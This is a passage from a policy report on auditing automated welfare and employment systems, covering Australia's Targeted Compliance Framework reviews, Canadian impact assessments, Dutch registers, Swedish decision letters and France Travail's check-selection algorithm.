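Deloitte advised DEWR to use complaints to decide which rules and cases to check first. An agency should sort complaints by the rule and software version involved, because a single wrongly suspended payment may be the first sign of a fault that affects hundreds of people. But an agency can receive few complaints and still be making many errors, because people don't notice every error that affects them. A jobseeker notices when her payment stops, but not when matching software leaves her off an employer's list.

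Any change to the software can create new faults. In Australia, fixing one defect in the compliance system introduced another, which went unnoticed for six months. The best protection is to run the same stored cases through the old and new versions and explain every difference. Suppose an agency changes a rule for people under 25 and reruns 10,000 cases. The recommendation changes in 640 of them, 610 of which concern people under 25. Someone has to explain the other 30 before the agency releases the new version.

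This comparison works only if the agency controls who can alter the software. The Algemene Rekenkamer found UWV's controls too weak to rule out unauthorised or unnoticed changes to its risk scan. The agency should also repeat its checks when the law changes. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* investigates payments that were cancelled when the law had changed but the system had not.

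### Impact assessments

Agencies also use several standard instruments, most of which cover only part of this work. A data protection impact assessment describes how an organisation will use personal data and the risks this creates for people. EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026) announced that the board of EU data protection authorities has adopted a common template for these assessments. The fundamental rights impact assessment under the AI Act is meant to be broader and should cover, for instance, which groups a system may harm.

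EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by several campaign groups, argues that most organisations concentrate on data security in their data protection assessments. Since the amended AI Act lets agencies reuse parts of that assessment, EDRi fears that they will skip the wider assessment. The groups opposed the whole amendment, but this worry is reasonable because agencies are already short of time. Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen, two auditors at the Netherlands Court of Audit, report in *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government* that one organisation had a small team working on more than fifty data protection assessments.

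Agencies write both assessments before they start using a system, so the first version can contain only expected effects.

In Canada, a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment sets a system's impact level. It has 51 questions about risk and 34 about safeguards, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Departments publish the completed forms.

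Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a model for employment insurance, where new information about claims leads to about 300,000 recalculations a year. The model predicts whether recalculating an old claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, so that the department can close claims in the last group without an officer's review.

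The department's answers put the model at level 1, the lowest. It answered that the clients were not particularly vulnerable, that the stakes were not very high, and that there were no trade-offs between clients' interests and the programme's aims. But the form also describes the worst case, in which the model closes the claim of someone who is owed more money.

The department states that the model identifies claims with no change at a rate of 90%, but the form does not make clear what this rate measures. If it means that nine out of ten closed claims needed no change, closing 100,000 claims would produce 10,000 errors. If it means that the model identifies 90% of the claims that need no change, the number of other claims it closes by mistake is unknown.

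As safeguards, officers check a random selection of the claims the model marks as unchanged and recalculate a claim if the client asks about it, and the system logs overrides. But the department had not consulted anyone outside the federal government or linked the system's decision points to legislation. At impact level 1, the system needed no peer review. A department that underestimates a system's impact can therefore avoid the review most likely to correct the estimate.

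### Public registers

A public register of algorithms used by government bodies includes a Dutch entry for UWV's *Job scout*, a profiling tool also translated as the Work Explorer. The entry lists the tool's inputs, including age, education, partial incapacity for work and whether the person thinks being out of work has more advantages than disadvantages. If the tool estimates less than a 50% chance of finding work within 12 months, UWV invites the person to an earlier interview.

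This is more than many agencies publish, and it lets a jobseeker question an input. But the entry contains no error rates, overall or by group, and its "considerations" field is empty. UWV mentions quality checks by an independent organisation but does not name it or give the results. It also describes equal treatment as giving everyone the same questionnaire and processing all answers the same way, which could be true of a model that wrongly flagged one group four times as often as another.

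UWV's page in the register, *Employee Insurance Agency*, listed 11 algorithms in spring 2026. Five had both a data protection and an ethical impact assessment, four had only a data protection assessment, and two were marked "N/A". One of those two finds candidates with disabilities for employers. If it uses AI to screen or rank them, it is probably high-risk under the AI Act, so the missing assessment is hard to justify. Outsiders would probably not know it was missing without the register.

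In the United Kingdom, central government bodies must publish records of their algorithmic tools. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counts 26 records from central government and 10 from devolved and local bodies. The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs jobcentres, was still finalising its records in April 2025, according to a minister's statement in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2025). That September the Information Commissioner ruled in ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2025) that the department could not withhold information about its AI tools on the grounds that it planned to publish the information later. An agency with no entry in a register may have no such tool or may not have reported one.

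### Audit frameworks and standards

The Netherlands Court of Audit has had a framework for auditing algorithms since 2021. It covers governance, data and models, privacy, and IT security. Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen explain that the auditors rate each safeguard as effective, partly effective or ineffective, and then rate the remaining risk. An ineffective safeguard means a high risk unless the context or some other measure reduces it. The auditors then decide whether the algorithm meets the requirements and, if it does not, how serious a criticism to make to the minister. Three of the nine algorithms they examined in 2022 met all the basic requirements.

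The court checked UWV's risk scan for 55 risks. Among other things, it found that UWV tested for indirect discrimination by age and sex but not yet by race or nationality. An outside auditor can notice a missing test more easily than the staff who designed the testing. However, the court bases its ratings on documents and interviews, so they depend on what an agency has recorded and cannot replace testing forecasts on new cases. The court also examined only three algorithms in that year's audit.

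The audit offices of Norway, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom produced *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, a guide for public auditors.

Management-system standards apply to an organisation rather than a particular model. The best known for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, requires an organisation to assign responsibilities, assess risks, carry out internal audits and correct problems, and an outside body can certify that it does so. The standard sets no maximum error rate for profiling jobseekers, so a certified agency could be using a model that predicts little better than chance, though its own procedures should eventually reveal this. Separate European standards are meant to support the AI Act, and the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), follows their development.

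### Secrecy and independence

An agency that buys its software may be unable to carry out several of these checks because the supplier treats the model as a trade secret. Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen argue that a public body remains responsible for an algorithm it has outsourced. Under the Australian Ombudsman's guidelines, agencies must obtain contractors' assurance that they have followed the law and good practice, according to Government News' *Government watchdog updates ADM guidelines*. This is better than having no assurance, but the contractor is still assessing its own work.

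An agency should solve this problem before signing the contract. Letier and colleagues want French public contracts to require documentation, traceability and access for auditors, and to allow the buyer to switch suppliers. An agency should also insist on the right to run its own test cases and publish the results. Testers can submit pairs of records that differ in one fact, or the same record ten times, without seeing the code, but they need the code, or at least detailed documentation, to find out why the results differ.

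Publicly built software can be just as closed. Arbetsförmedlingen, for example, refused to let researchers examine its model. An agency worried about security could let auditors inspect the model under a confidentiality agreement and publish only their findings.

Paid reviewers depend on their clients, who usually set the scope, supply the documents and may offer the next contract. A paid review can still be severe: Deloitte's work for DEWR found very little evidence linking the system to the law. But the reviewers also relied on a tool that the department licensed and hosted. It was based on the language model GPT-4o, and they used it, among other methods, to assess whether the code matched the requirements. Reviewers who use such a tool should check a sample of its results by hand and report how often it was wrong. The department later replaced the published report to correct some references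 and footnotes, according to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025).

A national audit office is in a stronger position than a private reviewer hired by the agency, because it chooses its own subjects and does not need the agency's business. The agency can bring a private reviewer closer to this independence by letting the reviewer choose which cases to test and by committing in the contract to publish the report whatever the findings.

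## What have audits and investigations found?

Since late 2024, Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software that penalise jobseekers for missed obligations, has undergone a Deloitte review, two Commonwealth Ombudsman investigations and a legal review. Examiners in Sweden and France have looked at narrower parts of the employment services' software. The findings depended a good deal on what each examiner could access.

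### How Australia penalises jobseekers

Many Australians on unemployment benefit have "mutual obligations", such as applying for a set number of jobs and attending appointments. In the main employment programme, private firms called providers agree these tasks with about 70% of jobseekers and report failures. The other jobseekers report online. Since July 2018, software has applied penalties based on these reports.

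If a jobseeker misses an appointment without a valid reason, her payment can stop until she gets back in touch, and she gets a demerit point. After three points, her provider must interview her about whether she can manage her tasks. After five points in six months, Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, considers the same question. If it decides that she can manage, she enters the "penalty zone", where she loses one week's benefit for the first failure and two weeks' for the second. After a third, her payment ends, and she must wait four weeks and apply again.

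According to Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), about 641,000 people a month had obligations in late 2024, and about 30% of them had a payment suspended at some point in the quarter. Because the framework makes no predictions, its mistakes come from wrong rules or wrong reports.

An earlier scheme known as Robodebt had already given Australians reason to be wary of automated benefit decisions. The government calculated overpaid benefit by averaging people's income from tax records over the year. A student who earned A$26,000 from July to December and nothing in the rest of the tax year, which ends in June, would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight all year, including the months when she had no income and was entitled to benefit. In November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the Federal Court made orders accepting that averaged data alone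 could not establish a debt. A royal commission reported on the scheme in July 2023, the same month that DEWR, the employment department, identified faults in its compliance software.

### Deloitte's review of the software

DEWR hired Deloitte in December 2024 to check whether the framework worked as law and policy required. For its *Targeted Compliance Framework Final Report* (2025), Deloitte interviewed staff, read policy documents, and studied the code and a sample of cases. The table gives the full results of the check of 368 coded rules described earlier.

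| Result | Rules | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully met | 83 | 23% |
| Partially met | 192 | 52% |
| Not met | 62 | 17% |
| No evidence | 31 | 8% |

The 285 rules marked "not met" in the table were not necessarily all unlawful, because that category covered both rules without support in law and rules that the reviewers could not find in the code. A rule without legal support may penalise people without authority, and a rule missing from the code may deprive them of a protection. DEWR's list also mixed rules about jobseekers with rules that only kept the software running, which no statute would mention. The number of rules that could have harmed someone is therefore unknown.

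The evidence on documentation is firmer. DEWR had no document linking the law to its policies and the code, and staff had to reverse-engineer the software to explain one person's penalty. Programmers had often written changes straight into the code instead of using the part of the system designed for rules, leaving thousands of lines that duplicated or contradicted one another. Some staff told Deloitte that nobody could predict the full effect of a repair. The law requires an official to make certain decisions before a penalty applies, but the reviewers received no records of these decisions.

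DEWR had already found three sets of faults itself.

| Found | Fault | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Two errors, present since 2018, wrongly imposed demerits, suspensions and cancellations | 1,165 |
| February 2024 | A repair of those errors introduced a new one | 73 |
| May 2024 | People moved on to penalties although they no longer had a fifth demerit and were waiting for an assessment | 88 |

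Deloitte objected to calling the 2023 and May 2024 faults "defects" because the code did what its designers intended, though they had misread the policy. Testing the code against its specification would not have caught such errors, since the specification was wrong too.

Deloitte also wrote that the 2018 errors went undetected for more than five years. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reports that DEWR's IT team identified an error in April 2020 that kept people in the penalty zone too long. Both accounts put the number of people affected at 1,165, so they probably describe the same fault. If so, some staff knew about it for three years before DEWR acted. In *Australia’s automated compliance tech a global outlier*, Brookes quotes a similar finding from Deloitte's review, that senior officials responsible for the framework still did not know about the faults in May 2025, after DEWR's head had announced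 them publicly.

DEWR also struggled to stop the software. On 24 September 2024 an official paused cancellations for people who did not get back in touch within four weeks of a suspension, but 45 more people lost their payments this way between October and December. DEWR blamed errors in its internal processes and began daily manual checks.

### How rare were the errors?

Deloitte could not give assurance that the framework reliably followed law and policy. It still advised against suspending the whole framework, partly because it put the detected error rate below 0.01%, compared with 5–6.5% for people processing data by hand.

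Deloitte does not show how it calculated an error rate below 0.01%. The 1,326 people affected are about 0.2% of the 640,000 with obligations in a given month. One can get below 0.01% only by counting every person again each month, which gives 38.4 million cases over five years and an error rate of about 0.003%. Most of those cases are months in which the software imposed no penalty and so had little opportunity to penalise anyone wrongly. A more useful rate would divide wrongful penalties by all penalties.

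The comparison with human error is also weak. Deloitte's human figure comes largely from research on spreadsheet errors, in which researchers look for mistakes. DEWR found its errors through limited checks, so the true number could be much higher. The same document's monthly average of suspensions is wrong because it is a quarter's total divided by four months instead of three.

Deloitte had no access to live data and only a restricted view of the older code, and its contract excluded legal judgements on individual cases. The Antipoverty Centre's *Second damning report in two weeks exposes government’s wilful negligence* complains that the scope also excluded inconsistencies in how providers suspend payments. The complaint is fair, because suspension was by far the most common way people lost payments.

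One of Deloitte's urgent recommendations was to review every adverse decision that the software processed. If that includes suspensions, the reviews would cover about 195,000 people a quarter and, at ten minutes each, occupy about 70 full-time staff. Reviewing a random sample of suspensions and all of the much rarer cancellations would be more practical.

### The invented references

A welfare academic noticed that some works cited in Deloitte's report did not seem to exist, and on 22 August 2025 a journalist from the *Australian Financial Review* asked the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) about them. DEWR (2025) has released the correspondence. The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed, and an apparently non-existent article by Carolyn Adams. It also gave the wrong title for an article by Terry Carney and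 cited it in support of advice on software design, although the article was about the conditions attached to benefits. Five days later the journalist sent DEWR further questions about the court cases Deloitte had cited.

Deloitte explained the errors in a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance (2025) has also released. With DEWR's consent, the reviewers had used a tool based on ChatGPT to analyse the code. Before publication, they also used ChatGPT and Deloitte's own assistant, MyAssist, to shorten a summary of the Amato case and to "complete and format" the references. Language models can invent plausible titles or page numbers when completing references. The summary of the Amato case also contained errors.

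The letter stated that Deloitte had told DEWR the cause of the errors. DEWR replied on 8 September that nobody had mentioned generative AI, and demanded the return of the final instalment, A$97,587. Deloitte refunded that amount, a little over a fifth of a contract that CFO Dive reports was originally worth about A$440,000. (*Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) gives about the same price in US dollars.) *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (Australian Greens, 2025) adds that the finance department learned of the errors from the press.

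Deloitte changed its account of its own checks. In September it wrote that staff had reviewed the AI output in line with company policy but missed some errors. In October its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised to DEWR in a letter and admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025).

Deloitte corrected the references and maintains that its findings stand. Its main findings about the software probably do, because they rest on DEWR's documents, staff interviews and the code, and DEWR's own decisions to pause penalties support them. The recommendations on how to design a compliance system deserve more caution because they rely more on published research. The counts of rules are also uncertain, because the reviewers used a language model in that work too and published no error rate.

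### Cancellations that skipped a legal step

The Ombudsman compared the law with what the agencies did. Before April 2022, the law said that an official "must" apply the penalty if they found that someone in the penalty zone had failed persistently and had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", and officials also had to consider whether the penalty was appropriate. For example, cancelling a payment might be too harsh for someone who missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon.

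The software still cancelled a payment automatically once an official recorded that the jobseeker had no reasonable excuse. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that cancellations under this rule were unlawful from April 2022 until DEWR paused them in July 2024. An official took part in each case, and Services Australia's procedure required them to speak to the jobseeker. This did not protect jobseekers because neither the screen nor the instructions prompted officials to consider what the law now required them to consider.

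DEWR told the Ombudsman that the amendment was meant to reflect existing practice, so it had planned no changes. Its policy staff had assumed that the lawyers knew how much of the process was automatic, and the lawyers had assumed that the policy staff understood the new wording. Both agencies' quality checks missed the problem. A check that compares decisions with the agency's own procedure cannot detect that the procedure is unlawful.

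The Commonwealth Ombudsman's follow-up report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025), counts 985 such cancellations, affecting 964 people. These are in addition to the 1,326 people in Deloitte's figures. By the Ombudsman's reasoning, every cancellation of this kind was unlawful, so an error rate for the whole system is a poor measure of the fairness of its harshest penalty.

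First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with 16% of the people using provider-based services. The software applied the same rule to everyone, so the difference must have come from who reached the final penalty. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded difficulty, such as mental illness or homelessness, that an official might have taken into account.

DEWR was slow to tell people. It paused the cancellations on 4 July 2024, informed the Ombudsman that December, announced the pause in February 2025 and began writing to those affected in June 2025. In February 2025, Services Australia was still warning at least one jobseeker that another failure could end their payment.

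### Were the providers' reports right?

Even software that followed the law exactly would have acted on unreliable reports from providers. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 failures that providers had reported for people in the penalty zone. After talking to the jobseeker, it rejected 27% of these reports, or about 4,900. Its recorded reasons included medical conditions (21%), confusion about the requirement (21%) and a major personal crisis (10%). Some of the confused jobseekers had turned up at the wrong time or place.

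Assessments made before jobseekers entered the penalty zone had similar results. From July to September 2024, Services Australia assessed 3,820 people and decided that 51% could not manage the tasks their providers had set. In about 60% of those cases, the main reason was information the jobseeker had not disclosed before. The Commonwealth Ombudsman warns that this favours people who can explain their circumstances to a stranger by phone.

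Most demerits and suspensions never get such a check. If 2.7% of them were wrong, a tenth of the rate among those checked, about 5,200 of the 193,000 people who received demerits in a single quarter in late 2024 would have received them wrongly. The rate is hypothetical, but wrong reports could easily outnumber the software faults that Deloitte counted.

The Ombudsman's investigators watched recordings of only four penalty interviews. In one, the official did not tell the jobseeker about the right to a review, but four interviews are too few to show how common this is. The evidence about the cancellation letter is stronger because the letter is a standard template. It includes the finding that the person had no reasonable excuse but not the official's reasons, and it puts the right to a review in small print at the end.

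### How many people were affected?

Estimates of the harm grew as examiners asked different questions. After DEWR paused more penalties in March 2025, ACOSS, the national body for welfare organisations, estimated that the latest failures had affected over 10,000 people. The Ombudsman also cited a *Guardian* analysis that counted more than 300,000 illegal cancellations connected with the rule on getting back in touch within four weeks.

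| People affected | What the figure counts |
|---|---|
| 45 | Cancellations that continued after DEWR's pause in September 2024 |
| 964 | Cancellations in which officials did not consider whether the penalty was appropriate |
| 1,326 | Three sets of software and design faults |
| Over 10,000 | Failures behind the penalties that DEWR paused in March 2025 |
| Over 300,000 | Illegal cancellations, by the *Guardian*'s analysis |

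These figures can't simply be added together because the groups may overlap. The Ombudsman did not investigate the cancellations behind the largest figure, so that figure is less certain than the 964. But the review that found the fewest victims looked only at faults that DEWR had already identified.

### What has changed in Australia

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) confirmed in its *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* (2025) that it accepted the Ombudsman's recommendations. In another statement that December, *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025), it confirmed that it accepted those that concerned it.

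DEWR had already contacted the 964 people in June 2025 to begin reviewing their cases. By 1 December it had recommended compensation for 651 of them, totalling A$936,125. The average was about A$1,440, close to four weeks of the basic benefit. DEWR meant to compensate only people whose payments would have continued if officials had made a lawful decision. By that standard, the missing step changed the outcome for about two-thirds of the people affected.

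The Commonwealth Ombudsman judged the compensation process unfair. Anyone who had also lost money through borrowing or late fees had to make a separate claim, sometimes three years after the event. DEWR's first letter did not give the date of the cancellation.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations announced money in *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) for compensation and for officials who will consider each person's circumstances, including the risk of homelessness and domestic violence, before reducing or cancelling a payment. Duggan, the department's head, then set out a staged return in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* and made the restart conditional on the department's own tests.

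According to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), cancellations for not getting back in touch within four weeks and suspensions for refusing work resumed on 26 October 2026. The same type of cancellation continued for 45 people in 2024. DEWR expects the other penalties to return in early 2027, and it began inviting people to claim compensation in October.

In 2022 Parliament required DEWR's head to set out a Digital Protections Framework, with rules on matters such as bias, privacy and the right to a fair hearing, but the framework is still not in place. DEWR drafted one, then waited for wider government work on automated decisions. It did not consult the public on a new draft until September 2026, more than four years after Parliament had asked for the framework.

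### Swedish regulators and the decision letters

Deloitte compared Australia with New Zealand, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden. Brookes reports that none of the other four relied heavily on automation, and that those using it did so mostly for analysis rather than enforcement. Sweden's examiners have therefore looked at different problems, mainly the profiling tool and how Arbetsförmedlingen explains its decisions.

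Sweden's privacy authority opened an inspection of the profiling tool in November 2026 after press reports, so it is too early to expect results. The inspectorate for unemployment insurance had reviewed the development of the agency's systems in 2023. In June 2026 the parliamentary ombudsman, who supervises public bodies, issued a decision about letters that Arbetsförmedlingen had kept in two versions.

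If the copy of a letter on file gives different reasons from the copy the jobseeker received, the official reviewing an appeal may defend reasons the jobseeker never saw. An auditor who reruns the case will also not know which explanation the jobseeker relied on. An agency can avoid this by storing the exact letter it sent.

The linguistic study *Too Far Away from the Job Market* examined whether the letters let jobseekers understand and challenge a decision. The letters presented the main influences on the score as reasons for the category. If a letter lists a jobseeker's time unemployed, age, occupation and postcode, she can check that these facts are correct. But she cannot tell from the list which of them helped her, how near she was to a cut-off, or whether correcting one would change the result, so she has little basis for a challenge.

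A useful letter would show whether each factor counted for or against the recommendation, and give one change that would have led to a different recommendation, such as adding a completed course missing from the jobseeker's record. It would also explain what the caseworker considered. Analysing the wording can identify where letters omit this information, but measuring how many people misunderstand the letters would require asking jobseekers to read them.

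### Choosing whom to check in France

In July 2026 the public learned that France Travail was testing an algorithm to choose which jobseekers to check. It uses 26 criteria and was trained on the results of past checks. The algorithm is separate from the agency's project on generative AI for checks.

Past checks are hard to learn from because staff did not choose people at random. Suppose two groups of 1,000 jobseekers each include 100 people who are not looking for work. Staff check 400 people in group A and find 40 cases, and check 100 people in group B and find 10.

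| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Not looking for work | 100 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
| People checked | 400 | 100 |
| Cases found | 40 | 10 |
| Rate among people checked | 10% | 10% |
| Rate if unchecked people count as compliant | 4% | 1% |

If two groups behave identically but staff check group A four times as often, an algorithm that treats everyone unchecked as compliant will rate group A four times as risky. Inspectors will then be sent to group A more often and find more cases there, and the next version will be trained on those cases. Training only on people who were checked avoids the mistake in this example. This method fails if staff chose people in one group on strong suspicion and people in the other at random.

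Random checks like those of the Dutch agency UWV would show whether the algorithm does better than chance and whether it singles out certain groups, which a list of the 26 criteria cannot show. The Cour des comptes, France's national audit court, has also reported on the agency's use of AI. Such auditors can demand internal records that campaigners usually obtain only through leaks or information requests.

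### Who could see which faults?

| Examiner | Could see | Could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agency's own staff | Individual faults in cases they checked | Errors in the agency's own reading of the law |
| Commissioned reviewer | Poor code, missing documents, rules with no clear legal basis | Anything outside the contract |
| Ombudsman | Unlawful practice, poor letters, unfair compensation | Faults hidden in the code |
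| Data protection authority | Missing legal basis, lack of real human decisions | Whether the forecasts are accurate or the help works |
| Audit court | Weak controls, missing tests, doubtful spending | Errors in cases it does not test |
| Researchers with case records | Accuracy, unequal errors, the effect of overrides | The model itself, if the agency withholds it |
| Press and campaigners | Projects and mistakes that officials have not disclosed | How common a fault is |

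The table is a simplification, because any examiner can bring in other skills, but the Australian cases follow it closely. DEWR's staff found the faults in case processing, and DEWR told the Ombudsman about the unlawful cancellations, but the Ombudsman had to explain how the department had misread its own law. Deloitte knew the code far better, but its contract left questions of legality to others.

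Neither Deloitte nor the department that had paid for the report noticed the invented references. An academic who knew the field found them by reading the footnotes. This is a good reason to publish assurance reports in full, including their sources, since outside readers may know things that neither the reviewer nor the client does.

The Swedish studies that compared predictions with jobseekers' later employment found problems that a legal or code review would probably have missed. Rambjer showed, without needing access to the neural network, that the software was barely better than random selection at choosing whom to leave alone. That result would hold even if the privacy authority inspected the tool and found it entirely lawful. In Australia, neither Deloitte's terms nor the Ombudsman's investigations covered whether the penalties help people find work.

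Examiners also differ in what they can make an agency do. Austria's data protection authority banned AMAS before the national launch, although the courts later disagreed with its reasoning. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman can only make recommendations. DEWR accepted the August 2025 recommendation to adopt the Digital Protections Framework, but more than a year later it had only a draft.
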